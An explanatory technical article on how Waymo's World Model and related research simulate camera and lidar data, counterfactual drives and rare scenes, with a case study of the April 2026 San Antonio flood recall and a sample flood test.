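
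A final network moves each generated point nearer or farther along the path of its laser pulse. The idea comes from *L3DR* (2026), which combines a range-image generator with a network that corrects the resulting shapes in 3D. HelloWorld's version can't create missing points.

The team tested the lidar generator on 100 recorded clips, using the real camera video as input and the real scans for comparison:

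| Measure | Generated lidar | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average range error | 2.28 m | 2.22 m |
| Distance between generated and real point clouds (Chamfer distance) | 1.07 m | 1.09 m |
| Error near the edges of objects | 0.88 m | 0.80 m |
| Points that match the next scan within 0.5 m, allowing for the car's motion | 67% | 83% |

The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each generated point to the nearest real point, plus the average distance from each real point to the nearest generated point.

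An average range error of more than 2 metres is large for a sensor with a precision of centimetres, but a small share of the pulses could account for much of it. If 5% of the pulses that should hit the elephant appeared to hit the building 30 metres behind it, they would add 1.5 metres to the average error over the animal. In a separate test, compressing and restoring real scans produced an average error of 0.40 metres, which suggests that most of the error comes from inferring the lidar data from video. HelloWorld did better than a version of Nvidia's Cosmos lidar generator, which had an average error of 6.2 metres in the part of the scene where the team compared them. However, Cosmos received single frames from three cameras, while HelloWorld received video from seven.

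The correction made the scans much steadier over time but slightly increased the Chamfer distance. The version in the table also combines neighbouring scans and runs after generation has finished. The 83% figure therefore doesn't apply to the scans driving software would receive during a closed-loop simulation.

The team also connected HelloWorld to Alpamayo 1.5, an open-source driving model, which used the generated camera images to choose the car's path. They do not consider this a validated closed-loop simulator, partly because HelloWorld doesn't model how other traffic reacts or how the vehicle responds to its controls.

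### No real scan to compare with

The errors in the table come from ordinary recorded drives, for which real scans exist. The HelloWorld team also produced lidar data from generated video of a clear morning and of light fog. They had no real scans to compare these with, so they gave no error figures. They describe the fog example as an illustration, not a measured physical simulation, and warn that good results with recorded video do not show that generated video works equally well.

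The elephant scene has the same problem, and the World Model may also never have trained on a lidar scan of an elephant. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, objecting to reliance on synthetic data: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that developers aren't doing enough testing to know whether world models are good enough. Waymo replied that its model has "the highest level of realism to date" on internal benchmarks, but did not provide the results.

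The camera images and the lidar data can agree even when the elephant's shape is wrong in both. A system like HelloWorld generates the lidar data to fit the video, so if the video shows an elephant whose legs are too short, the lidar data will probably show short legs too.

Another option is to run object-detection software on the generated data. Wang and colleagues did this with software trained on real data, and it detected vehicles about as well in generated lidar as in real lidar. But they showed this only through examples, and vehicles are common in the training data. If the software missed a simulated elephant, engineers would not know whether the elephant was unrealistic or the software would also miss a real one, which is the kind of failure they want to find through simulation.

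A stronger test would be to remove every lidar scan of some unusual object, such as a horse or a crane, from the post-training data. Engineers could then have the model generate scans of that object and compare them with the real ones. This would measure how well the model handles objects it knows only from video. Waymo has enough recordings to run this test on many kinds of object, but it has not published one.

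Waymo could also simply park a car beside an elephant enclosure and scan an elephant. That would capture the animal's shape and the reflectivity of its skin, though not its behaviour in traffic. Good scans from inside a tornado or a raging fire would be much harder to get.

### What carries over from video, and what may not

An elephant's shape is the part most likely to carry over. Video shows animals from many angles, and the way their outlines change as the camera moves contains information about their 3D form. Motion should carry over reasonably well too, because video shows how the legs and trunk move.

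Getting the size right is harder. In a single image, a 3-metre elephant 30 metres away looks as tall as a 1.5-metre calf 15 metres away, but lidar pulses return from them after 200 and 100 nanoseconds respectively. A model has to judge the distance from clues such as where the animal's feet meet the road and how wide the lanes are. General video often gives no absolute scale. In HelloWorld's training data, only the fleet recordings have camera movements measured in metres, and the team had to mark which clips had a true scale. The World Model's accuracy on size probably also depends on how well it combines general video with Waymo's own measurements.

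Reflectivity is harder still to learn from video. Lidars typically use infrared light, and a surface that looks grey to a camera may be bright or dark in the infrared. *3D and 4D World Modeling*, a survey by Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), lists surface material among the inputs researchers can give a generator, because it affects how much laser light comes back. A prompt that mentions an elephant doesn't provide this information, and the model may give the elephant's skin the reflectivity of something that looks similar, such as concrete.

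For a surface wider than the laser beam, the strength of the reflection is roughly proportional to *ρ*/*r*², where *ρ* is the reflectivity and *r* is the distance, so the lidar's maximum detection range is roughly proportional to the square root of *ρ*. If a lidar can just detect a surface with 20% reflectivity at 150 metres, it can detect one with 10% reflectivity only up to about 106 metres. A model that gave the elephant a reflectivity of 20% instead of 10% would therefore make it detectable about 44 metres farther away than it should be. At 65 mph, this would give the driving software about an extra second and a half to react. At 30 metres, the same error would make little difference to whether the lidar detected the elephant.

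Smoke and spray are more complicated because a pulse can reflect partly from the droplets or particles and partly from an object behind them. Depending on how thick the smoke is, a lidar in the fire scene might record scattered points within it, an apparent wall, or a vehicle on the far side of the smoke. Video shows how smoke looks in visible light but not which reflection the sensor would record. Wang and colleagues account for the stretching of the returning pulse, which may help here, but they do not report separate results for smoke or spray.

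Still water can reflect lidar pulses away from the sensor. A pulse from a sensor 2 metres high meets water 30 metres away at an angle of less than 4 degrees, and most of the light continues away from the car. A real scan may therefore have a gap where the water is. It may also show false points below the surface if the light bounces from the water to a house and returns by the same route. A model trained mainly on dry roads might instead generate a flat surface. Waymo has not published a check for this error in its simulated flooded cul-de-sac, although its cars' handling of deep water became a practical problem in San Antonio in April 2026.

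HelloWorld's results provide little information about missing reflections. The average range error covers only directions in which both the real and the generated pulse returned, so it excludes reflections the model left out or invented. The team also warns that compression can lose thin structures and rare returns, which could include the elephant's tail or a loose strap on a truck.

Whether such errors matter depends on what the simulation is testing. A realistic shape and position may be enough to test whether the Driver will steer around a large, unfamiliar obstacle 30 metres away. But reflectivity and missing returns could determine how soon it detects a dark animal in the rain.

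### Starting from a real dashcam video

The World Model can turn ordinary phone or dashcam video into a simulation, which Waymo demonstrated with scenes from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Waymo says this method gives the "highest degree of realism and factuality" because the simulation comes from actual footage.

A driver in Botswana or Thailand, for example, might film an elephant crossing the road. The animal's size, gait and reaction to the car would then come from a real encounter rather than a model, but engineers would still need to generate the lidar data.

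Waymo has not explained how the World Model performs this conversion, but Wang and colleagues describe a separate Waymo model that does a similar job. It takes video from one ordinary camera and generates eight camera views and roof lidar data. Waymo thanks eleven of the paper's fifteen authors in its World Model announcement.

Training the model required recordings of the same drive from both a dashcam and a Waymo car, and no large collection of these existed. The researchers therefore made artificial dashcam videos from Waymo's own recordings. They rebuilt about 100,000 ten-second scenes in 3D, using a form of Gaussian splatting that can handle moving objects, then rendered each scene as a dashcam might have filmed it, with varying lenses, positions and mounting angles. They paired these videos with the real Waymo sensor data. The artificial videos sometimes had blur or other defects, but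 the model learned to produce the real recordings.

The system generates the camera and lidar data together and lets each influence the other. It generates each frame using its previous output, so errors can accumulate, as they can in Genie 3. To limit this, the researchers trained the model further on imperfect sequences it had generated. Sequences longer than about 30 seconds still drift: the lidar geometry can shift slightly, and the sensors may appear to lose their calibration.

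Wang and colleagues asked 26 people to rank results from their full system, a simpler version of it, and X-Drive, an earlier system they adapted for the task. With dashcam videos as input, participants ranked the full system's camera images first 83% of the time and its lidar data first 68% of the time. With internet videos, the figures were 85% and 58%. Participants judged how realistic the results looked and how well they matched the input, so the rankings don't measure accuracy.

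The researchers tested the system on 1,000 three-second recordings from Waymo cars with an extra camera on the front bumper. The system generated the other sensors' data from that camera's video, and the Chamfer distance between its lidar data and the real scans was 13% lower than X-Drive's. However, a calibrated camera on a Waymo car is an easier starting point than an unknown dashcam on another vehicle.

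Wang and colleagues also criticize the alternative, writing that scenes which generative models create from nothing often have physically implausible motion and sensor data too unrealistic for validating a driving system. They are discussing earlier work in general, not the World Model, whose elephant appeared three months before their paper. Still, their criticism is a good reason to treat an invented elephant mainly as training material or a way to look for weaknesses, and to demand more evidence before using it to show that the Driver is safe.

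Dashcam conversion is factual only for what the camera filmed. If a dashcam has a 120-degree field of view, the model has to generate the other two-thirds of the surroundings, along with all the lidar data. It might leave out a motorcycle that was approaching from behind, or add one that wasn't there. People also tend to save and share videos of unusual events, so the available videos are a good source of difficult situations but a poor guide to how often they happen.

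As in log replay, the footage follows the path of the car that recorded it. If the Waymo Driver turns into a side street to avoid the elephant, the model has to generate views the dashcam never recorded.

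## The rerouted drive: replaying a recorded trip with different actions

A counterfactual simulation reruns a recorded situation with something changed, such as the car's route or another driver's behaviour. Waymo showed two examples in its announcement. In one, the World Model simulates a recorded drive along both its original route and a completely new one. The other is the encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, where generated images replace the recording partway through.

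Waymo gives the example of using such a simulation to ask whether the Driver could have "safely driven more confidently instead of yielding". To answer that, engineers need to know what the sensors would have picked up from the car's new positions and what the other people on the road would have done, neither of which is in the recording.

### When the car leaves the recording

Researchers call the gap between a car's recorded position and its simulated position pose divergence, or simulation drift. This gap grows quickly. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 10 metres per second and braked to a stop over four seconds, but the new software keeps driving at the same speed. By then the simulated car is 20 metres ahead of the recorded one, and none of the camera images from that moment match its position.

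Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that the unresponsive drivers in log replay also seem far more aggressive than real people.

In the wrong-way encounter, such problems matter very quickly. If both vehicles are doing 45 mph, they approach each other at about 40 metres per second and close a 100-metre gap in two and a half seconds. If the software swerves half a second earlier than the recorded car did, the rest of the recording is useless as sensor input.

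Waymo has not explained how the handover to generated images works. One published model, *X-World* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, can continue from several recorded frames. After a handover like this, the model has no real images to correct it, so errors can accumulate as they do in Genie 3. In a real encounter, the wrong-way driver might swerve to the same side as the Waymo car, but a simulation that keeps the other vehicle on its recorded path would never include that.

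### Separate inputs for the car and its surroundings

Driving action control sets what the simulated Waymo car does. Scene layout control sets the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and where other road users are and how they behave. Because these inputs are separate, engineers can vary the car's speed while keeping the traffic fixed, or vary what an oncoming driver does while keeping the same driving software.

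*X-World* shows how a model can receive such inputs. Four numbers describe the car's action at each moment, giving its speed, path curvature, roll and pitch. Each road user has a category, such as SUV or pedestrian, and a position, and so does each lane line and road boundary. The network processes road users, road elements and text in separate branches to reduce interference between them, and it receives the action through a different mechanism.

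Separate inputs don't guarantee that the model has learned separate effects. In recorded traffic, a car nearly always slows when the car in front brakes. A model trained on such recordings could learn to show the scene slowing down in that situation, even when the action input is to keep going. The data also contains few examples of the unusual actions that counterfactual simulations often require. In XPeng's training set, normal driving made up 74.8% of the cars' speed behaviour and standing still 21.0%, leaving 4.2% for everything else, including hard acceleration.

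Scene layout control can produce contradictory scenes. If an engineer turns one traffic light green, the crossing road's light should turn red, and the drivers there should stop. A model that follows the instruction literally may instead show green lights on both roads.

### Would it have been safe to go?

Suppose a Waymo car was waiting to turn left across an oncoming lane. A car in that lane was travelling at 13 metres per second (29 mph) and was 60 metres from the point where their paths would cross. The Waymo car yielded. If it had turned, it would have needed five seconds to clear the lane.

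| What the oncoming driver does | Time to reach the crossing point | If the Waymo car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded speed | 4.6 s | Collision |
| Speeds up by 1 m/s² | 4.0 s | Collision |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² after one second | 5.3 s | Misses by 0.3 s |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² after one second | Never reaches it | Stops about 5 m short |

The road, the cars and the Waymo car's action are the same in every row, so the outcome depends on how the oncoming driver responds. The recording doesn't show which row is right, because the driver kept a steady speed while the Waymo car was waiting and there was no reason to brake. Log replay would keep the driver at that speed even after the Waymo car pulled out, and would report a collision.

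A useful answer is therefore a set of probabilities. If 80% of drivers would brake firmly, 15% gently and 5% not at all, the turn would cause a crash one time in 20. A single simulation would probably show no crash, and even 32 independent simulations would have a 19% chance of showing none. Engineers would also have to decide what counts as safe, because a turn that avoids a crash only because someone else brakes may still be bad driving.

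### Modelling the other drivers

The simplest reactive drivers follow a formula. In the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a car's acceleration is

*a* · [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²],

where *a* is its maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver wants, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the gap its driver wants. The desired gap increases with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. When the gap is half the desired length, the last term equals 4, and the car brakes at three times *a* or more.

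An IDM driver is never distracted and never misjudges a gap. Montali and colleagues call such drivers overly accommodating, which is the opposite of log replay's fault. In the left-turn example, replay makes turning look too dangerous, and IDM could make it look too safe if the formula treated the turning car as the vehicle ahead. Changing the formula's parameters helps somewhat. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes interPlan, a benchmark with 80 hand-designed situations and both conservative and assertive IDM drivers.

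Waymo's challenge encouraged researchers to learn driver behaviour from data instead. Entrants' models received about one second of recorded traffic and had to produce 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The models had to update each road user's position ten times a second and keep the software for the Waymo car separate from the software for the traffic. The score measured how probable the real outcome was under the distribution of the 32 versions, using nine features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions.

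A model in which everyone keeps a constant speed and heading scored 0.287. The best entry scored 0.645, and a copy of the real outcome scored 0.722. One learned model scored 0.421 when it produced 32 different futures but only 0.338 when it repeated its most likely one, so the scoring rewards variety. *MDG* (2025) reports a later model that scores within 0.2% of the best results on the benchmark's main measures. That model replans only once a second, and the oncoming car in the example travels 13 metres in that time.

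Researchers disagree about whether simulated drivers should crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) argues that unintended collisions make test results harder to interpret. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained its drivers through self-play, in which copies of the same software learn by driving among one another in thousands of recorded situations. Montali and colleagues note that some drivers are distracted, and that a poor driving system should sometimes collide with them. Some entrants filtered out futures with collisions, which could also remove crashes the tested car caused.

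Both concerns are valid, but they apply to different uses. Engineers learn nothing about the Waymo Driver when a simulated driver crashes because of a software fault. To answer the left-turn question, though, they need simulated drivers who crash as often as real drivers do, and for the same reasons. The challenge can't fully confirm that a model has achieved this, because it compares the simulated traffic with the recording, which doesn't show how people would have responded to a turn that the Waymo car didn't make.

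Other researchers control simulated road users more individually. *RealEngine* (2025) puts a separate copy of a driving model in each vehicle. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives selected people and vehicles intentions and instructions, such as to get out of a car or pick something up, while the simulator enforces physical limits. These methods can produce unusual behaviour on request, but they don't show how often it occurs.

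#### Traffic on a street the recording never reached

The recording also contains no traffic for the streets on a completely new route. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo model that generates this traffic. The model works with boxes on a map rather than camera images. It predicts each road user's position, size and heading, and whether it is present and visible, so a pedestrian can disappear behind a bus and come out again. It also predicts the traffic lights. In an older version, the original vehicles all stayed near the Waymo car and tended to come to a standstill.

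Tan and colleagues simulated 60-second drives and compared statistics such as speeds and the number of vehicles entering the scene with real recordings. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, the new model averaged 0.24, against 0.44 for the older version and 0.42 for IDM. Its collision rate was less realistic than theirs, partly because it sometimes placed a vehicle in the car's path before it had information about where the car was going. Updating every second instead of every eight seconds reduced the mismatch in collision rates from 0.45 to 0.31. If a crash occurs in a simulation like this, engineers have to check whether the simulator caused it.

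The older version also controlled the Waymo car and the surrounding traffic with a single model. Tan and colleagues say this could lead to collusion, in which other drivers make room for the car's turn before any real driver could have known about it. The new system controls the car and the traffic separately. Four of the paper's nine authors also appear in the World Model's acknowledgements, but Waymo has not said whether it connects this system to the World Model.

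### Rebuilding the scene with Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting supplies new camera views by rebuilding the recorded scene from translucent blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To draw an image, the computer projects the blobs onto the camera's image plane, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. A pixel's colour is

*C* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *α*ᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − *α*ⱼ),

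where *c*ᵢ is a blob's colour and *α*ᵢ its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the colour. A second blob with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 40%, and whatever lies behind them supplies the last 20%.

In the usual version, the software starts with a rough set of blobs, draws the scene from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real photograph and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. This works well near the recorded path. Farther away, the software has had no good images to check its results against, as *FlexDrive* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains.

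A blob can be in the wrong place and still look right from the recorded path. Suppose part of a lane marking is 20 metres ahead, and the software places it 22 metres away along the same line of sight. It looks right from the original camera position, but if the camera moves 3 metres sideways, the marking appears about 13 pixels from where it should be in a 1,920-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree field of view. Driving straight makes such errors more likely, because objects ahead appear to move only slightly as the car approaches.

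The recording never captured some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) explains that moving a vehicle in the reconstructed scene similarly exposes holes where the vehicle used to be, and leaves its old shadow behind.

#### How quality falls with distance

To measure the decline, researchers need real photographs from the new positions. For *Para-Lane*, Ni, Du and colleagues (2025) drove along three parallel lanes at 25 locations, reconstructed each scene from one lane and compared the results with photographs from the others. For *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) combined existing recordings of the same places, including different routes through junctions.

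Both teams used PSNR, a measure in decibels that equals 10 · log₁₀(*M*²/*E*), where *M* is the largest possible pixel value and *E* is the average squared error. A drop of 3 decibels roughly doubles the squared error. These are the results for standard Gaussian splatting:

| New viewpoint | PSNR along the recorded path | PSNR from the new viewpoint | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane over (Ni and colleagues) | 22.99 | 17.05 | 3.9 times |
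| Two lanes over (Ni and colleagues) | 22.99 | 16.26 | 4.7 times |
| Lane change (Han and colleagues) | 21.36 | 16.37 | 3.2 times |
| Different route through a junction (Han and colleagues) | 21.22 | 14.99 | 4.2 times |

Most of the loss in image quality occurs within the first lane. Recording more than once helps. When Ni and colleagues reconstructed a middle lane from recordings of the lanes on both sides, PSNR was 18.74. Part of the drop comes from changes in light between recordings, but Han and colleagues tested a method that adjusts for lighting, and its score still fell from 28.62 to 19.36 at junctions. Both teams left moving objects out of these comparisons, so the figures describe only the easier, stationary part of the scene.

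Newer methods have improved images more at small shifts from the recorded path than at large ones. In tests on Waymo data, *DriveSplat* (2025) did better than its competitors at shifts of 1 and 2 metres, but at 5 metres all methods performed about equally. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) kept nearby lane markings clear at 3 metres, though the background got worse in the version without fine-tuning. In tests for *Drive2Gauss* (2026), which builds its scenes from generated video, every method did worse as the shift increased, up to 4 metres.

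These results support Waymo's criticism of purely reconstructive methods, which it says "suffer from visual breakdowns" when the simulated route is too different from the recorded one. On a new street, the car is soon tens of metres away from anything it recorded. Waymo published no comparable measurements for its own model. It says the model maintains "good realism and consistency" on new routes, but a simulated street can look realistic and still have an invented driveway or a missing lane. Since Waymo's cars cover the same areas repeatedly, the company could check for such errors by comparing the buildings, kerbs and lane markings in a rerouted drive with another car's recording of that street.

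### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction works best for the kind of example Waymo gives of driving action control, in which a car goes instead of yielding. In the left-turn example, the Waymo car eventually made the turn, so its cameras passed through nearly all the positions the simulation needs, only at different times. A splatted scene can show the real junction from those positions, including its faded markings and the hedge that partly hides the oncoming lane. A generative model might tidy up the markings or thin out the hedge, and either change could alter the driving software's decision.

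A stored 3D scene also stays the same between runs, so engineers can test two versions of the driving software in identical surroundings and attribute any difference to the software. They can use the scene's geometry to measure the distance to a kerb or check for a collision. *Instant NuRec* (2026), from Nvidia, argues that generative models lack this advantage because they produce 2D images without an explicit 3D state. Waymo's generated lidar supplies 3D points, but it doesn't by itself give engineers a fixed scene to reuse.

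Fitting the blobs to one recording used to be slow, sometimes taking hours. *Instant NuRec* uses a neural network, trained on about 40,000 driving clips, to predict all the blobs at once. It reconstructs 10 to 20 seconds of video from several cameras in about 1.5 seconds. At that rate, a million clips would take about 417 hours. It puts moving road users in a separate layer from the road and buildings, and its output does not include invented content.

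Waymo itself uses reconstruction, including for the 100,000 splatted scenes behind its dashcam converter. Reconstruction is the better starting point for a small change to a recorded drive. Generation is necessary when the car turns into a street it never recorded or the scene has to contain something new. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which presents a generative simulator, puts the limit of reconstruction in a similar place, at the edge of the "captured corridor".

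#### Combining the two

Several research teams reconstruct what the cameras recorded and generate the rest. *HorizonForge* (2026) creates flawed views from altered camera paths, pairs them with clean ones, and trains a video model to correct the flaws. *SymDrive* (2025) repairs views progressively farther from the recorded path and uses the repaired images to improve the blobs, so the corrections become part of the stored scene. *RECAST* (2026) generates a complete 3D vehicle from a single recorded view, so engineers can turn the vehicle or move it into another lane without exposing a missing side.

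Generative repair has not always helped. In Han and colleagues' tests, a splatting method with a generative component did much better than standard splatting when the camera only turned to face a new direction (a PSNR of 23.33 against 19.53), but slightly worse for lane changes and different routes through junctions. The method dates from 2024, and later systems use stronger video models. PSNR also penalises a plausible guess that differs from the real scene. This is often appropriate for a driving test, because a repair model that fills a hole with empty pavement may have removed a pedestrian.

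### Long rollouts and the efficient variant

Some encounters take a long time to play out, such as Waymo's example of two drivers negotiating who goes first in a narrow lane. Waymo says longer simulations need more computation and make it harder to keep the quality stable. It has a more efficient variant of the World Model for such scenes. Waymo showed four long clips at four times normal speed: passing a stopped vehicle in fast freeway traffic, driving through a busy neighbourhood, climbing a steep street with motorcyclists, and encountering an SUV making a U-turn.

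Waymo claims a "dramatic reduction in compute" with high realism, but gives no figures for either. It doesn't say what a simulated mile costs, how long a usable run can be or how the variant's errors compare with the full model's. It also doesn't explain how it made the variant.

Published methods suggest some possibilities. One is to reduce the number of steps in which a video generator turns noise into video, since its cost is proportional to that number. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models as World Models*, review three ways to do this by distillation, with a student model that imitates a teacher:

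- In step-reduction distillation, the student learns to reach in one step the result that the teacher reaches in several. One such method cut a video model called Wan from 48 steps to 6.
- In consistency distillation, the student learns to jump to the same finished result from any stage of the noise removal, which makes a single step possible.
- In adversarial distillation, a second network tries to tell the student's output from real or teacher-made video, and the student learns to make that harder.

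If a model needed ten GPU-hours to generate each hour of driving, a million simulated miles at 25 mph would take 400,000 GPU-hours. Cutting the number of noise-removal steps from 48 to 6 would reduce that to 50,000, assuming those steps account for all the computation.

Caching also saves work by letting the model reuse intermediate results, which are stored in a key-value cache. Without one, a model that generates video frame by frame would process all the earlier frames again for each new one. For one minute at 24 frames a second, that would mean processing about a million frames in total instead of 1,440. But the cache grows as the video gets longer, and eventually the developers have to compress it or discard old frames, along with any information the model needed from them.

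Neither technique keeps a long simulation accurate. According to He and colleagues, distillation mainly makes generation faster, and long runs also need ways to preserve memory and control errors. Simulated traffic also drifts. In Tan and colleagues' simulations, the average mismatch with real traffic rose from 0.19 in 30-second runs to 0.25 in five-minute runs.

A faster model may also be less reliable in the situations that matter most. A student model that imitates its teacher well on average could still fail to reproduce a thin cable across the road or an unusual manoeuvre by a motorcyclist. Waymo could test this by running the same rare scenes through both versions of the World Model and checking whether the Driver makes the same decisions.

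## The San Antonio flood of April 2026

On 20 April 2026, ten weeks after Waymo announced the World Model, an unoccupied Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a creek. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and "proceeded at reduced speed".

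The filing omits the city and what happened to the car next. A Waymo spokesperson confirmed the following day that floodwater had swept the car away, according to FOX 4's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026). The car ended up in Salado Creek, according to Navarro and Clayton's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), and Waymo took most of that Friday to get it out. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area the day the car was swept away, both tagged "considerable", the middle of the National Weather Service's three threat levels.

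Another empty Waymo car had got stuck in high water in San Antonio about two weeks earlier, and cars with passengers had got stuck in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Waymo therefore already had a few real examples of deep water, presumably with full sensor data, whereas it presented the elephant as almost impossible to record in quantity.

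### The recall

The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, which all run the same software, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. According to Waymo, on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that restricted where and when its cars may drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from higher-speed roads with an elevated risk of flooding. The filing doesn't indicate that a car that met deep water anyway would now respond differently. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed it around the start of May. Waymo also said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026).

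The public record still does not describe the final remedy. NHTSA's 11 May letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the remedy as "not supplied" and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have filed one by early December. It did describe a remedy for its later recall over freeway construction zones, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo may have changed how its cars respond to floods without announcing it, but nobody outside the company can tell what it changed or how it tested the change.

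### The flood Waymo had already simulated

The February announcement included a generated clip of a suburban cul-de-sac that Waymo described as "completely submerged in stagnant flood water with floating furniture", but no public source shows whether Waymo used the World Model to train or test the Driver on flooding, either before or after the April incident. Waymo may never have run a scene like the one in San Antonio. It may have run one and scored the result wrongly, or run one in which the simulated sensor data for the water wasn't realistic enough. It may also have found the fault but not yet released a fix. The public record is consistent with all of these possibilities, so the incident doesn't show whether the World Model is useful.

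The flood in the clip also differed from the one in San Antonio. A cul-de-sac is a low-speed street, and Waymo says the defect is limited to higher-speed roads. Even if the Driver had stopped every time in tests there, engineers could have missed the fault. The water in the clip was still, while the water in San Antonio was moving strongly enough to carry a car away. If the whole street is already under water, the scene may also have no dry edge where the car should stop.

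### Detecting water and stopping for it

There are at least two ways for a car to detect a flood, slow down and still drive into it.

One possible fault is that the software detects the water too late. Suppose it recognises the water from 25 metres away and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a wet road. From 25 mph the car stops in about 16 metres, before it reaches the water. From 40 mph it needs 40 metres to stop, so it enters the water at about 24 mph. The fault would then appear only on faster roads, which matches Waymo's description.

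The other is to recognise the water in time and choose to continue. Stopping on a fast road can be dangerous because the driver behind may not expect it. Let *S* be the expected harm from stopping, *W* the expected harm from driving into impassable water and *p* the probability that the water is impassable. Stopping is better when *pW* is greater than *S*, or when *p* is greater than *S*/*W*. If driving into impassable water is 50 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever *p* exceeds 2%. If the software treats stopping as ten times as harmful as in that example, the threshold rises to 20%, and a car that estimates the probability at 10% will continue. Waymo has not said that its software makes this calculation, but any system that drives in the rain has to make a similar trade-off, since it can't stop for every puddle.

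Waymo describes the fault as a response to detecting the water and doesn't mention distance, which suggests a bad choice more than late detection. But it left the form's entry for the defect's cause blank, so late detection is still possible.

To test how early the software recognises deep water, engineers need realistic sensor data, including rain, darkness, reflections and the gaps that still water can leave in a lidar scan. But they may not need any images to test whether the car stops once the software has recognised the water. A simulator that skips the sensors, as Carcraft usually did, could give the software the information that the lane 80 metres ahead may be impassable. If the car slowed but drove on, the engineers would have found the fault.

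Realistic images would still help with cases between these two. An engineer's message might present the flood as a fact, while a dark, rainy scene might leave the software only 10% sure of it. A car that always stops when its software is sure of a flood may keep going when the software is unsure.

Training has a similar problem, because engineers have to decide what to reward. If the scoring penalises stopping on a 40 mph road more than driving through water, practising in thousands of realistic floods will teach the car to drive through them. The simulator must also show accurately what happens when a car enters the water. A model trained on videos of cars splashing through puddles might show the car emerging safely from half a metre of fast-moving water, and a score based only on collisions wouldn't penalise that.

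### How deep is too deep?

A test also needs a definition of impassable water, and Waymo's filing gives no depth. A rough calculation shows why depth matters. It assumes a car that weighs 2,200 kilograms, about as much as the Jaguar I-Paces that Waymo ran in San Antonio, with a flat, watertight underside of 8 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. Each centimetre of water above that level supports 80 kilograms of the car's weight. The tyres still carry 1,800 kilograms in 20 centimetres of water but only 200 in 40 centimetres, and the car floats at about 43 centimetres.

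Moving water pushes on the car with a force of about ½*ρC*_d*Av*², where *ρ* is the water's density, *C*_d a drag coefficient, *A* the submerged area facing the current and *v* the speed of the water. If the water is 40 centimetres deep and flows across the road, *A* is about 1.2 square metres. With a drag coefficient of 1, a current of 1.3 metres per second (walking pace) pushes with about 1,000 newtons, which is roughly all the grip the tyres have left if the coefficient of friction is 0.5.

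An extra twenty centimetres of water can therefore turn an unpleasant crossing into the loss of the car, and muddy water may look much the same at both depths. The car has to estimate the depth from clues such as how much of a kerb or another car's wheels is showing. A detailed map might also help. If it shows that the road at the edge of a still pool is 60 centimetres higher than at the bottom of the dip, the water is about 60 centimetres deep at its deepest. Waymo has not said whether its cars use maps this way.

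### A sample test

The following table illustrates what a basic test might include and is not Waymo's procedure. In this example, shallow water is 5 centimetres deep and deep water is 40 centimetres.

| Road | Water in the car's lane | Other conditions | The car passes if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph street | 5 cm, still | Daylight | Slows and drives through |
| 25 mph street | 40 cm, still | Daylight | Stops before the water, then finds another route |
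| 40 mph road | 5 cm, still | Night, heavy rain | Slows and drives through |
| 40 mph road | 40 cm, flowing across the road | Night, heavy rain | Stops before the water, then finds another route |
| 40 mph road | 40 cm, flowing across the road | The same, with a car two seconds behind | Stops before the water, braking early enough for the car behind to stop too |
| 40 mph road | Depth impossible to judge | Night, heavy rain | Treats the water as deep |
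| 40 mph road | 40 cm, but only 5 cm in the next lane | Other cars getting through in the next lane | Changes lanes safely, or stops without blocking the shallow lane |

The test in the fourth row is the closest to what happened in San Antonio. A car that slowed to 10 mph and then drove into the water would fail it. The shallow-water tests are included because a car that stopped for all water would pass every deep-water test but be useless in the rain.

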